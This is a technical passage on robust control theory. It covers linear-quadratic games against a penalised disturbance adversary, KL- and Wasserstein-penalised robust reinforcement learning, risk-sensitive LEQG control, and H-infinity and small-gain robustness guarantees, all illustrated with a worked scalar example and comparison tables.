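The agent's gain is 0 when one step is left, because the control then affects only a state that the objective does not include. The gain is −1.02 with two steps left, then −3.66, −5.17 and −5.45 with three, four and five left, and it approaches −5.4957 as the horizon grows. None of the gains for the last three steps would stabilise the system if the agent used it forever, but this does no harm when the game is about to end.

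The values can't decrease as the horizon grows, since the adversary can choose to apply no disturbance in the extra step. They also can't exceed a solution P of the Riccati equation that satisfies the positivity condition, because the recursion preserves order. If one stage's matrix is below P, the next one is too. The sequence is therefore nondecreasing and bounded above by P, so it converges, and its limit solves the infinite-horizon equation.

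Random noise doesn't change the gains, but it adds a cost that depends on whether the adversary sees the current noise before acting. Suppose that independent noise with covariance W enters at every step. If the adversary acts before seeing the noise, as in the 2021 paper, the long-run average cost per step is the trace of PW. If it sees the noise first, as in the game of Lee and colleagues, the average is the trace of P̃W, because the adversary can choose the best input to add to that noise. In the scalar example with a noise variance of 1, the two averages are 33.97 and 53.81, after subtracting the penalty on the adversary's input.

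### Why the smallest solution is the right one

A Riccati equation for a game can have several positive semidefinite solutions. The minimal solution, the P for which x'Px is lowest at every x, gives the value of the game. This is because the backward recursion starts from zero and increases but never exceeds any of these solutions, so it converges to the smallest.

In the scalar game the second root is negative and the question doesn't arise. It does arise when somebody fixes the agent's gain in advance and asks for its worst-case cost. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues use the equation

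P_K = Q + K'Ru K + (A − BK)'P̃_K(A − BK)

where P̃_K comes from P_K by the same formula as before. For the LQR gain K = −5.2025 at the price 2.0736, this is a quadratic with two positive roots, 35.50 and 72.85, and both satisfy the positivity condition.

To tell them apart, add up the costs over the first N steps when the adversary plays the policy that belongs to one of the roots. The one-step equation makes the total

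P_K x(0)² − P_K x(N)²

For the root 35.50, the adversary's gain is about 1.50 and the state shrinks by a factor of 0.58 per step. The last term vanishes, and the total from a starting state of 1 is 35.50. For the root 72.85, the adversary's gain is about 9.03 and the state grows by a factor of 1.71 per step. The last term then grows without limit. The adversary is penalized for ever larger pushes, and its payoff is minus infinity, so 72.85 solves the equation but is not the total cost under these gains.

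The worst-case cost of the LQR gain is therefore 35.50, about 4.5% above the 33.97 that the agent can guarantee with K\*. As the disturbance penalty falls, the two roots move towards each other and meet when the penalty reaches 1.54, the same threshold found earlier with the steady push. Below that, no root satisfies the positivity condition. For the gain −4.6 the threshold is 3.64, so its equation has no real solution at a penalty of 2.0736.

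### What has to hold for a solution to exist

Some of the requirements don't involve the adversary. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) lists the usual ones for the LQR. The system must be stabilisable, meaning that some gain K makes A − BK stable. The state cost must also penalise every deviation that doesn't die out by itself, which is roughly detectability. A positive definite Q penalises every deviation, so here we only need to check stabilisability.

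The penalty on the disturbance, Rw, must also be large enough. Lee and colleagues (2022) let the disturbance act directly on every component of the state (C = I) and set Rw = γ²I for some number γ. They show that some controller keeps the worst-case average cost finite if and only if the game Riccati equation has a solution that is positive semidefinite and smaller than γ²I. The gain from this solution also stabilises the system when there is no disturbance. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the solution to disturbances that enter through an arbitrary matrix C, and the condition becomes the familiar one that γ²I − C'PC is positive definite.

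Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) also assume that Q − L\*'Rw L\* is positive definite, and use this to prove that the pair of gains is the unique saddle point. The running example violates this assumption because Q = 1 and L\*²Rw ≈ 1.618, so the difference is about −0.618.

The agent can therefore achieve a lower cost by letting the system blow up than by playing K\*. Suppose the adversary commits to the policy w = −0.8834x and the agent does nothing. The state then grows by a factor of 2.83 per step. Each step adds x² to the total cost for the state and subtracts 1.618x² for the disturbance, a net cost of −0.618x², so the total falls to minus infinity. No engineer would want the agent to follow this policy, because the real state diverges.

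Bu and colleagues call the extra assumption nonstandard and avoid it by considering only pairs of policies under which the state goes to zero. The saddle-point inequality holds among those pairs. The restriction seems reasonable, because the agent's policy is meant to keep the system stable. The restriction matters only for the half of the inequality in which the agent deviates. The other half, which protects an agent who plays K\*, holds against every disturbance, whether or not the state goes to zero.

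That protection requires the agent to keep observing the state. If it computed its controls in advance for the undisturbed system and applied them without adjusting them, the effect of a single push would grow by a factor of 2.7 at every later step.

### Changing the price

The table shows how the scalar solution changes with the price. The last column is the closed-loop factor when the adversary doesn't push.

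| Price Rw | P | P̃ | K | L | A − BK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 32.22 | 32.22 | −5.2025 | 0 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 32.56 | 35.14 | −5.2607 | 0.175 | 0.333 |
| 2.0736 | 33.97 | 53.81 | −5.4957 | 0.883 | 0.227 |
| 1 | 36.10 | 192.2 | −5.8497 | 1.950 | 0.068 |
| 0.85 | 36.89 | 1,564 | −5.9811 | 2.346 | 0.009 |
| 0.8325 (limit) | 37 | infinite | −6 | 2.402 | 0 |

As the penalty Rw on the adversary's input increases, the adversary has less incentive to disturb the system, C Rw⁻¹C' goes to zero, and the solution approaches the LQR solution. At a penalty of 10, the gain is already within about 1% of the LQR gain.

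As the penalty Rw falls, the value P rises by only 15% between the LQR and the last row, but P̃ goes to infinity because its formula divides by Rw − C²P, which reaches zero at Rw = 0.8325. The agent then puts infinite weight on the next state, so it avoids any deviation it can foresee, whatever the control cost. Its gain becomes A/B = −6, which cancels the present deviation in one step. With several state variables, P̃ usually becomes infinite in one direction first, and the limiting gain cancels only the deviation in that direction.

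### The critical price

The number 0.8325 can also be derived directly. With K = −6, the cost from a state of 1 is 37, and the next state is zero unless the adversary pushes. A push of w puts the next state at a distance of 0.15|w| from zero, which adds 37 × 0.0225w² = 0.8325w² to the agent's cost. When the penalty coefficient on the adversary's push is 0.8325, the penalty for every push equals the cost it adds, and the value of the game is still 37.

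Other gains don't lower this threshold. With K = −6, the effect of one push doesn't carry over to the next. A weaker gain lets the effects of successive pushes accumulate, which is why the LQR gain needed a penalty of 1.54. A stronger gain makes the state overshoot the target, which an adversary can exploit by alternating the direction of its pushes.

Below the critical price, no policy of the agent has a finite worst-case cost. At a price of 0.8, for example, the finite-horizon values are 1, 7.21, 24.28, 34.82 and 36.89. With five steps remaining after a push, the adversary can therefore force a net cost of 36.89 times the squared state. A large push w adds about 0.0225 × 36.89w² ≈ 0.830w² to the cost, which exceeds the adversary's penalty of 0.8w². The agent chooses its control without seeing the push, so it can't prevent this, and the worst case is already unbounded in a game of six steps.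 At prices closer to 0.8325 the adversary needs more steps, but some finite number is always enough.

Solving the Riccati equation is not enough to detect this failure. With a penalty weight of 0.8 on the adversary's input, the equation still has a positive root, P ≈ 37.23, and the formulas give K ≈ −6.04, L ≈ 2.52 and a closed-loop factor of 0.360. These values appear to continue the table. Only checking the positivity condition shows that they don't solve the game, because 0.8 − 0.0225 × 37.23 ≈ −0.038, which is negative.

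The root is the value of a different game, in which the agent sees each disturbance before it chooses its control. This agent can cancel a disturbance w at a cost of about w²/9, so its worst-case cost is finite whenever the penalty coefficient on w² is above 1/9. At a coefficient of 0.5, the value is about 41.1 if the agent sees the disturbance first and infinite if it doesn't. The order of moves determines whether the value is finite for coefficients between 1/9 and 0.8325, and has no effect on the value above 0.8325.

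The critical value of Rw thus measures how well the best possible controller can limit the damage from disturbances it can't foresee. The designer chooses Rw, but its critical value depends on the system and the cost matrices Q and Ru. For a more complicated system, the designer can find the lowest workable value by bisection, solving the equation at a trial value, checking the positivity condition, and raising or lowering the value accordingly.

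The square root of the critical price, here about 0.912, corresponds to what Zhang and colleagues in the 2021 paper call the optimal level of disturbance attenuation, which is closely related to the H-infinity norm. They warn that a controller that achieves this level can be too sensitive to modelling errors to use, and they design for a looser level instead. The scalar example doesn't show this fragility, at least for errors in A, since the gain of −6 still stabilised the system when the true A was 3.4. It does show that the problem changes abruptly at the critical price. At a price of 0.85, the agent can hold the worst-case cost from a state of 1 to 36.89, but at 0.83 it can't guarantee any finite cost.

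## A Kullback-Leibler penalty on the model leads to the same game

The adversary in the LQ game pushes the system and pays for the size of each push. Much of robust reinforcement learning gives the adversary a different move: it replaces the model. Given the current state and control, the nominal model assigns a probability distribution p to the next state. The adversary puts another distribution q in its place and pays τ times the divergence KL(q‖p), where the designer chooses the weight τ > 0. The agent's problem is

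min over policies of max over q of E_q[ Σ cost(t) − τ KL(q(t)‖p(t)) ]

This is KL-regularised robust reinforcement learning. A large τ keeps the adversary close to the nominal model, and as τ goes to infinity, the problem becomes the ordinary one with no adversary.

The KL penalty here restrains the adversary and leaves the agent free to choose any policy. Many learning algorithms, including some that fine-tune language models, instead keep the model of the environment fixed and penalize the KL divergence between the agent's new policy and a reference policy, which restrains the agent.

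*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) studies this problem with finitely many states and actions and calls it a soft robust Markov decision process. The older "hard" version is the special case in which the penalty is zero for models within a given distance of the nominal one and infinite for all others. Zhang, Hu and Li recommend the soft version for designers who can't say exactly which models the adversary should be allowed to use.

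### The variational formula

The maximisation over q ranges over all probability distributions, which looks hopeless, but it has a closed form. If the cost J depends on a random outcome, then

max over q of { E_q[J] − τ KL(q‖p) } = τ log E_p[exp(J/τ)]

The proof takes a few lines, and Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, gives it for bounded J. Let q\* be the density proportional to p·exp(J/τ). Substituting q\* into the definition of the divergence gives, for every q,

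E_q[J] − τ KL(q‖p) = τ log E_p[exp(J/τ)] − τ KL(q‖q\*)

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero at q = q\* and lowers the total everywhere else, so the adversary picks q\*.

Suppose a robot falls with probability 10%, and the cost is 10 if it falls and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is 1. With τ = 5, the adversary multiplies the probability of a fall by e² and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which raises the probability of a fall to about 45%. The expected cost is then 4.51, and subtracting the Kullback-Leibler penalty of 2.04 leaves 2.47. The right-hand side gives the same value, 5 log(0.9 + 0.1e²) ≈ 2.47. The adversary makes bad outcomes more likely, but only those that the nominal model already allows.

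For a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, J has no upper bound and the expectation of exp(J/τ) can be infinite. The adversary's best payoff is then infinite too.

### The same problem without an adversary

The right-hand side of the formula contains only the nominal distribution. An agent that minimises τ log E_p[exp(J/τ)] trusts its model completely but dislikes variation in the cost. When τ is large, the expression is approximately

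E_p[J] + Var_p(J)/(2τ)

so the agent accepts a somewhat higher average cost in return for a smaller spread. This is risk-sensitive control. With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise it goes by the name LEQG, for linear exponential quadratic Gaussian.

In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) connect several such descriptions of one decision rule, in which the agent unusually dislikes risk, holds beliefs slanted towards bad outcomes, or faces a malevolent opponent that picks the model. They note that some of these problems are easier to solve and others easier to interpret. Economists call the version with a fixed weight on the divergence "multiplier preferences".

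When there are many steps, the adversary chooses a noise distribution at each one, and this choice may depend on the state and control. By the chain rule for KL, the divergence between the two distributions over whole runs equals the expected sum of the divergences at the individual steps. Without discounting, penalising each step is therefore equivalent to penalising the whole run, and J in the formula can be the total cost.

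With a discount, applying the log-of-exponential formula at every step is different from applying it once to the discounted total. Zhang, Hu and Li apply it at every step, to the value of the next state. They prove that this form of risk sensitivity has the same value functions as the soft robust problem, both for a fixed policy and at the optimum. Their weight on the divergence is 1/β, where β measures aversion to risk. If an agent instead applied the formula once to the discounted total, its aversion to risk would fade over time, because discounting shrinks later costs.

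### Gaussian noise in the linear system

In the linear system, let w now be random noise with mean zero and covariance W:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Cw(t)

The adversary chooses a new distribution for w. Suppose first that it may only move the mean, from zero to m. The divergence is then half the squared shift measured in standard deviations, and the adversary pays

τ KL = (τ/2) m'W⁻¹m

This is the penalty in the LQ game, with disturbance price

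Rw = (τ/2)W⁻¹

The adversary may in fact choose any distribution, and the variational formula covers them all. Write y = Ax + Bu as before, and suppose that the cost from the next state onwards is quadratic with matrix P, plus a constant. The nominal density of w is proportional to exp(−w'W⁻¹w/2), which is exp(−w'Rw w/τ). The density q\* is therefore proportional to

exp( (1/τ)[ (y + Cw)'P(y + Cw) − w'Rw w ] )

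The square bracket is the adversary's payoff in the one-step LQ game. It is quadratic in w, so q\* is Gaussian. Its mean lies where the bracket peaks, which is the adversary's best push in the game, and its covariance is

(τ/2)(Rw − C'PC)⁻¹

The nominal covariance is (τ/2)Rw⁻¹, so the adversary also widens the noise. This requires Rw − C'PC to be positive definite. Otherwise the density does not decay in some direction, and its integral is infinite. The risk-sensitive cost is therefore finite exactly when the game's positivity condition holds.

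Evaluating the integral gives the adversary's best payoff:

τ log E_p[exp((y + Cw)'P(y + Cw)/τ)] = y'P̃y − (τ/2) log det(I − Rw⁻¹C'PC)

where P̃ is the inflated matrix from the game. The last term doesn't depend on the control. The agent minimises x'Qx + u'Ru u + y'P̃y, exactly as in the game, so P solves the same Riccati equation and the gain K is the same.

Falconi, Ferrante and Zorzi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust LQG Control under Distributed Uncertainty*, derive this Gaussian worst case, with its shifted mean and larger covariance, while solving a harder problem that limits the divergence at each step. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on derivative-free methods, state that for finite horizons LEQG, the LQ game and a disturbance attenuation problem have the same optimal gain when their parameters match. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under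 Input Randomization*, gives the recursion in nearly the notation used here. The main risk in comparing these papers is overlooking differences in how they scale the penalty parameter.

| Source | Parameter | Value in terms of τ |
|---|---|---|
| Jang | θ | 1/τ |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | β | 2/τ |
| Petersen | τ, for half the quadratic cost | τ/2 |
| Falconi and colleagues | λ, for half the quadratic cost | τ/2 |

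The factor of two is easy to miss. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, an online lecture on Hansen and Sargent's methods, first penalizes the adversary by θw'w for a deterministic push and then by θ times the divergence for a change of distribution, and it gives the same gains for both. But shifting the mean of standard normal noise by w gives a divergence of w'w/2, so the two problems match when the second weight is 2θ.

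### The scalar system with noise

In the running example, suppose w has variance σ². A price of Rw = 2.0736 then corresponds to τ = 2 × 2.0736σ² = 4.1472σ². The solution is the one already found, with P ≈ 33.97 and K = −5.4957. Under optimal play the adversary gives the noise a mean of −0.8834x, the same as its deterministic push in the game, and multiplies the variance by

2.0736/(2.0736 − 0.0225 × 33.97) ≈ 1.58

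so the standard deviation rises by about 26%. With a single state variable this factor is also P̃/P = 53.81/33.97.

Lowering τ lowers the penalty coefficient in the game, and the critical coefficient of 0.8325 corresponds to τ = 1.665σ². When τ is below this value, every policy has an infinite risk-sensitive cost.

The optimal gain now depends on the noise variance. The LQR gain does not, and Jang stresses that risk-sensitive control loses this property, called certainty equivalence. If the designer fixes τ = 4.1472, a noise variance of 1 gives the solution above. If the variance rises to 2.0736, the weight on the adversary's squared disturbance falls to 1 and the optimal gain moves to −5.85. At a variance of 2.5, the problem has no solution.

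Noise that the agent adds to its own controls, as learning agents often do in order to explore, is an exception. Jang proves that it doesn't change the optimal gain, provided that the cost is computed from the control actually applied, including its random part. If the cost is computed from only the intended control, the gain does change. The total cost rises in both cases, and the variance of the added noise has an upper limit, which is about 0.174σ² in the scalar example.

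The divergence can also help an engineer judge whether a given τ is reasonable. Hansen and colleagues want the agent to guard against models that are hard to tell apart from the nominal one with a finite amount of data. The divergence measures how easy they are to tell apart, because it is the average amount each new observation adds to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true model. Once the scalar system has settled down under the worst-case noise, the divergence is about 0.078 per step, with 0.062 from the wider variance and 0.016 from the shifting mean. After 40 steps the log-likelihood ratio averages about 3.1, or odds of more than 20 to 1 against the nominal model. An engineer could rule out this adversary and choose a larger τ with thousands of logged steps that fit the nominal model, but not with only a few dozen.

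### Estimating the penalty from simulation

The right-hand side of the variational formula uses only the nominal model, so an algorithm can in principle estimate that side from ordinary simulated runs without training an adversary. Zhang, Hu and Li build on this in a method that learns from a fixed dataset without first estimating the transition model.

A few runs with large J dominate the average of exp(J/τ), which makes its expectation hard to estimate from samples. In the scalar example with τ = 4.1472σ² and K = −5.4957, the expectation is finite for runs of any length. But the variance of exp(J/τ) is finite only if the expectation of exp(2J/τ) is, and doubling the exponent has the same effect as halving the coefficient on the disturbance penalty in the LQ game, to 1.0368. With that coefficient, the worst case for this gain is infinite for runs of five or more steps. The sample average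 then has infinite variance and is usually too low until an extreme run appears. Zhang and colleagues add in the 2021 paper that the logarithm biases gradient estimates, and that a fixed number of samples doesn't control this bias. They therefore work with the LQ game.

### Where the two adversaries differ

Although the gains agree, the values don't. The KL problem adds a constant at every step,

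−(τ/2) log det(I − Rw⁻¹C'PC)

which is 0.954σ² in the scalar example. Over an infinite horizon these constants add up without limit, so the total cost is infinite and the designer has to work with the average cost per step. The matrix P still describes how the cost depends on the starting state.

If the adversary could only shift the mean, this constant would still be C²Pσ² ≈ 0.764σ² per step. The rest is the adversary's gain from widening the noise, minus the KL penalty for doing so. Petersen makes the same comparison in general form, with a trace in the shift-only version and the logarithm of a determinant in the KL version.

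In the KL problem, the adversary chooses the distribution of the noise but not its outcome, whereas in the LQ game it chooses the push itself. Only the shift in the noise's mean affects the agent's gain K, because extra variance adds the same amount to the objective whatever the control.

In continuous time the widening disappears. Hansen and colleagues explain that a finite divergence lets the adversary change the drift of a diffusion but not its volatility. An observer could measure the volatility exactly from any stretch of continuous data, so a model with a different volatility has infinite divergence from the original.

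The divergence can be infinite in discrete time too, whenever q gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under p. Take a robot joint whose angle follows the equation angle(t+1) = angle(t) + 0.01 × rate(t) exactly, with noise only in the rate. A model with 0.011 in place of 0.01 produces angles that are impossible under the nominal model. Its divergence is therefore infinite, and the adversary can't use it at any τ, however small the error. If the nominal model has no noise, as in many physics simulators, the adversary can't change anything.

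The relation Rw = (τ/2)W⁻¹ has the same effect less drastically, since it penalizes a disturbance a hundred times as heavily in a direction with a hundredth of the noise variance. In the LQ game, the designer picks C and Rw freely and can let the adversary push wherever the model is doubtful. In the KL version, the noise covariance fixes the relative penalties, and τ only scales them. This works well if the designer fitted W to data, so that it reflects what the model failed to predict, but less well if W describes only sensor noise or wind and the doubtful part of the model is a mass or a friction coefficient.

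### A limit instead of a penalty

The designer may prefer to say how far the true model can be from the nominal one. The adversary then gets a KL ball, the set of all q with KL(q‖p) ≤ d, and pays nothing inside it. Petersen, James and Dupuis introduced such a constraint on the noise distribution in 2000 for finite-horizon control in discrete time, and Petersen's overview derives its link with the penalty. For a fixed policy,

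max over q in the ball of E_q[J] = min over τ > 0 of { τd + τ log E_p[exp(J/τ)] }

provided that the right-hand side is finite for some τ. This is the Lagrange multiplier argument used earlier for a cap on energy, with divergence in place of energy. To find the best policy, the designer solves the penalty problem for a range of values of τ and keeps the one with the lowest total.

Petersen works out a small example in which the outcome is a standard normal number and the cost is half its square. The bound d is 1/2, which is the divergence produced by a shift of one standard deviation. The nominal cost is 0.5, and such a shift raises it to 1. The worst distribution in the ball has mean zero and about 3.15 times the nominal variance, and it raises the cost to 1.5731. The ball thus contains distributions that raise the cost more than any shift of equal divergence. A designer who cares only about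 shifts therefore gets a more conservative design than needed, because it also protects against these other distributions.

He also lets the limit grow with the state and the control by adding a quadratic term in x and u to d. A fixed d describes parameter errors poorly because the divergence caused by an error in A grows with x², and the added term covers such errors. His numerical example has two state variables and noisy measurements over 500 steps, and the true effect of the control may be anywhere from 50% to 150% of its nominal effect. The standard controller was slightly better at the nominal value, but the robust one was much better over the range as a whole.

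A single limit for the whole run lets the adversary save its budget for one moment. Falconi and colleagues give the example of an aircraft controller that prepares for one absurdly strong gust. They instead set a separate limit at each step, which gives each step its own multiplier and produces a risk-sensitive controller whose risk aversion changes over time. Their algorithm chooses all the multipliers at the start, from the initial state. The best multiplier for a later step would depend on the state reached by then, so the value they compute seems exact only if each limit has to hold on average over states. If each limit has to hold in every state, the value is an upper bound.

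With a fixed τ, the adversary's divergence depends on the state. In the scalar example, the divergence in one step is about 0.45 when x = σ and about 39 when x = 10σ. This is why Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, object to fixed penalties, which don't guarantee that the worst case lies inside the set the designer had in mind. They solve the problem with hard limits on the divergence at each step, for a controller that sees only noisy measurements, and prove that a linear policy is still optimal.

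To simplify the presentation, they restrict the adversary to independent, zero-mean noise, and they note that the results extend to other means with minor changes. This restriction removes most of what makes the LQ game interesting. If the controller could see the exact state, its best gain against such noise would be the LQR gain, which is optimal for every covariance. The adversary can therefore influence only how the controller estimates the state from its measurements.

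Fochesato and colleagues also suggest how to choose the radius. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising its divergence from the true system, so the fitted likelihood gives an estimate of how large the ball should be. They relate the ball to conditional value at risk as well. A distribution that concentrates on the worst fraction β of cases multiplies probabilities by at most 1/β, so its divergence is at most log(1/β). The worst expected cost over a ball of radius log 20 ≈ 3.0 is therefore at least the average cost of the worst 5% of cases. RARL had only an analogy for this relationship. The inequality is more precise, but it may be far from tight.

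### Wasserstein penalties

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and the squared version averages the squared distance moved. Unlike the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance is finite even when two distributions give zero probability to each other's outcomes, so it works for a nominal model with little or no noise.

In the linear-quadratic case, a squared Wasserstein penalty also leads to the same gains. Suppose the adversary's penalty is Rw times the average squared distance by which it moves the noise. It can then choose how far to move each value of w separately, as if it saw the noise before pushing. Lee and colleagues used this kind of adversary, and the noise costs it adds involve P̃ instead of P. The table compares the three adversaries in the scalar example at Rw = 2.0736, where all of them lead to K = −5.4957.

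| What the adversary chooses | Worst-case noise variance | Constant per step |
|---|---|---|
| A push, before the noise occurs | σ² | 0.764σ² |
| A noise distribution, with a KL penalty | 1.58σ² | 0.954σ² |
| A noise distribution, with a squared Wasserstein penalty | 2.51σ² | 1.211σ² |

The Wasserstein penalty doesn't depend on the noise covariance, so doubling the noise changes neither the adversary's penalty for a given shift nor the optimal gain. A hard limit on the Wasserstein distance is less convenient than a penalty. Fochesato and colleagues compare their method with earlier work on Wasserstein sets for the same kind of control problem, which relied on gradients from automatic differentiation. With KL sets, the best responses of both the controller and the adversary have closed forms.

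## What the saddle-point policy guarantees when the model is wrong

The LQ game and risk-sensitive control both give the scalar system the gain K\* = −5.4957. Both derivations assume an adversary that plays optimally and is penalized for its disturbances, but a real machine has no such adversary. The argument for using K\* anyway has three steps. First, a bound on the agent's cost holds for every disturbance. Second, it limits how much the controlled system can amplify a disturbance. Third, a model error of limited size acts like a disturbance that the system can't amplify enough to become unstable.

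### A cost bound for every disturbance

Suppose the agent plays u = −K\*x. In the one-step equation of the game, x'Px equals the maximum over w of the bracket, so any particular w gives at most that much:

x(t)'Px(t) ≥ cost(t) − w(t)'Rw w(t) + x(t+1)'Px(t+1)

Here cost(t) is the real cost of the step, x'Qx + u'Ru u, without the adversary's penalty. Add up these inequalities for the first N steps. The terms in P cancel except for the first and the last, which leaves

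Σ cost(t) ≤ x(0)'Px(0) + Σ w(t)'Rw w(t) − x(N)'Px(N)

The last term is never positive, so the inequality still holds without it. Letting N go to infinity then shows that the agent's total cost is at most the value of the game plus the penalty-weighted energy of the disturbance.

The proof makes no assumption about how the disturbance w is generated. The disturbance can be a nonlinear function of the state, depend on the whole history, or be a sequence fixed in advance.

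The bound also comes with an exact expression for its slack. At each step, the two sides of the first inequality differ by

(w + L\*x)'(Rw − C'PC)(w + L\*x)

which is zero only if the disturbance is the adversary's own choice, w = −L\*x. A single push of w = −10 from a starting state of 1 shows how large the slack can be. The bound is 33.97 + 207.36 ≈ 241, and the actual cost under K\* is about 129.

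If the disturbance never stops, the totals are infinite, but dividing by N shows that the average cost per step is at most the average of w'Rw w. In the scalar system, an adversary capped at |w| ≤ 1, like those in RARL, can therefore force an average cost of at most 2.07 per step, even though K\* comes from a game with no cap.

### The H-infinity norm

Now let the system start at the target, so that x(0) = 0. The bound becomes

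Σ cost(t) ≤ Σ w(t)'Rw w(t)

All the cost now comes from the disturbance, and the total can't exceed the disturbance's energy weighted by Rw. Control theory expresses this bound as a property of a linear system with input v = Rw^(1/2)w, whose energy is the adversary's penalty, and output z = (Q + K'Ru K)^(1/2)x, whose energy is the agent's cost. The system's H-infinity norm is the largest possible ratio of the output's size to the input's size, where size means the square root of the energy. The inequality above shows that this norm is at most 1 under K\*.

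Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, give a second, equivalent definition. Feed the system a sine wave, measure how much it amplifies the wave, and take the largest amplification over all frequencies (and over all directions, if w has several components). In symbols, the norm is the largest singular value, over all angles θ, of

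(Q + K'Ru K)^(1/2) (e^(iθ)I − A + BK)⁻¹ C Rw^(−1/2)

With one state variable, the weighted norm can be worked out by hand. Under K\*, the closed-loop factor A − BK is 0.227, and the amplification at angle θ is 0.582 divided by the distance between e^(iθ) and 0.227. That distance is smallest for a constant push (θ = 0), where it is 0.773, so the largest amplification, and therefore the weighted norm under K\*, is 0.753. A push that changes sign at every step (θ = π) is amplified by only 0.474.

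The cost bound alone would allow a norm of exactly 1, but the slack makes the norm strictly smaller. The slack vanishes only if the disturbance equals −L\*x at every step, and a system that starts at zero then stays at zero. Any disturbance that moves the state must therefore depart from this rule. Because the system is also stable when both players use their equilibrium gains, the energy of these departures is at least a fixed fraction of the disturbance's energy. In the scalar system, the cost is at most 0.753² ≈ 57% of the price-weighted energy. The capped adversary can therefore force an average cost of at most about 1.17 per step, which it achieves with a constant disturbance.

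### Three forms of one condition

Many gains other than K\* also have a norm below 1. Zhang and colleagues (2020) call the corresponding requirement the robust stability condition, and a gain that meets it is robustly stabilising. They give three equivalent versions of the condition.

The first version uses the Riccati equation for the worst-case cost matrix P_K of a fixed gain K. The gain must be stabilising, and the equation must have a positive semidefinite solution for which Rw − C'P_K C is positive definite. The adversary's best response to K then exists and has a finite value.

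In the second version, called the bounded real lemma, an inequality replaces the equation. Some positive definite P must satisfy

x'(Q + K'Ru K)x − w'Rw w + x⁺'Px⁺ < x'Px, where x⁺ = (A − BK)x + Cw

for every x and w that are not both zero. For a fixed K the inequality is linear in P, so standard software for semidefinite programming can search for a suitable matrix. Any P it finds is a certificate: summing the inequality over time, as before, proves a cost bound for that gain.

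The third version is that K is stabilising and its weighted H-infinity norm is below 1.

The scalar system shows how the versions are related. For the LQR gain, the Riccati equation has two roots, 35.50 and 72.85, and every P between them satisfies the strict inequality. For K\* the interval runs from 33.97 to 84.64, so P = 50 certifies both gains. For K = −4.6, where the norm is 1.325, the equation has no real root, so no P certifies that gain.

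The threshold penalties found earlier also follow from the norm. The threshold for a gain is the current penalty times the square of the gain's norm, which gives 2.0736 × 0.861² ≈ 1.54 for the LQR gain. For K\* it is about 1.17, so K\* would still have a finite worst-case cost if the penalty on the adversary were little more than half the value used in the design.

The stabilising gains lie between −8.22 and −3.78. With a disturbance penalty of 2.0736, only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 are robustly stabilising, and the saddle-point gain is one of these. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) describes this type of problem as minimising an upper bound on ordinary performance while keeping the H∞ norm below a fixed value. This is why the saddle-point gain isn't K = −6, which has a lower norm but a higher cost on the nominal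 model.

### The small-gain argument

So far w has been an arbitrary sequence. When the model is wrong, w depends on the state, which depends on earlier values of w, and the energy of w isn't known in advance. A large state produces a large disturbance, which might produce a still larger state.

The small-gain theorem, which Zhang and colleagues trace to work by Zames in 1966, gives a condition under which this feedback loop is stable. The controlled nominal system turns the disturbance v into the output z and multiplies its size by at most the system's H-infinity norm. The model error turns z back into v and multiplies its size by at most a factor called the gain of the error. If the product of the H-infinity norm and this gain is below 1, a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop, and the system is stable.

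For K\* the cost bound gives a short proof of a slightly weaker statement. Suppose the error has a gain of at most δ, with δ < 1. Up to any time N, the price-weighted energy of the disturbance is then at most δ² times the agent's cost so far. Substituting this into the cost bound gives

Σ cost(t) ≤ x(0)'Px(0) + δ² Σ cost(t)

and hence

Σ cost(t) ≤ x(0)'Px(0)/(1 − δ²)

The total cost is finite and Q penalizes every deviation, so the state must go to zero. The argument therefore proves stability and also bounds the cost when the model is wrong. The full theorem replaces the upper limit of 1 on δ with the reciprocal of the actual norm. For K\*, this reciprocal is 1/0.753 ≈ 1.33.

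Cui and colleagues state the condition without the weighting, for a penalty of the form Rw = γ²I. The norm must then be below γ, and the model error, which they associate with the gap between simulation and reality, may have a gain of up to 1/γ.

The error can be nonlinear, change with time and have memory. It must be stable by itself, meaning that it turns any finite-energy input into a finite-energy output. It must also enter the system through the matrix C, as the adversary's input does.

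### What the scalar system tolerates

Suppose the true A is 2.7 + D. The model error D is equivalent to a disturbance w = −Dx/0.15, whose size, weighted by the disturbance penalty, is 9.6|D||x|. Under K\* the output z has size 5.586|x|, so the error has a gain of 9.6|D|/5.586 ≈ 1.72|D|. The product of this gain and the norm is below 1 as long as |D| < 0.773.

The same number follows from the closed-loop factor, since 1 − 0.227 = 0.773. The disturbance penalty and the cost weights enter both the norm and the gain of the error, but they cancel in one dimension. The table gives the results for several gains. An error in B produces a disturbance proportional to the control, so the limit on that error is the limit for A divided by the size of K.

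| Gain K | Weighted norm | Largest error in A, either direction | Largest error in B, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1.325 | 0.370 | 0.080 |
| −5.2025 (LQR) | 0.861 | 0.641 | 0.123 |
| −5.4957 (game) | 0.753 | 0.773 | 0.141 |
| −6 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| −6.6 | 0.953 | 0.730 | 0.111 |

The game policy tolerates about 21% more error in A than the LQR policy. It also tolerates more error in B, since the motor can lose 31% of its effect under K\* before the system becomes unstable, compared with 27% under the LQR gain.

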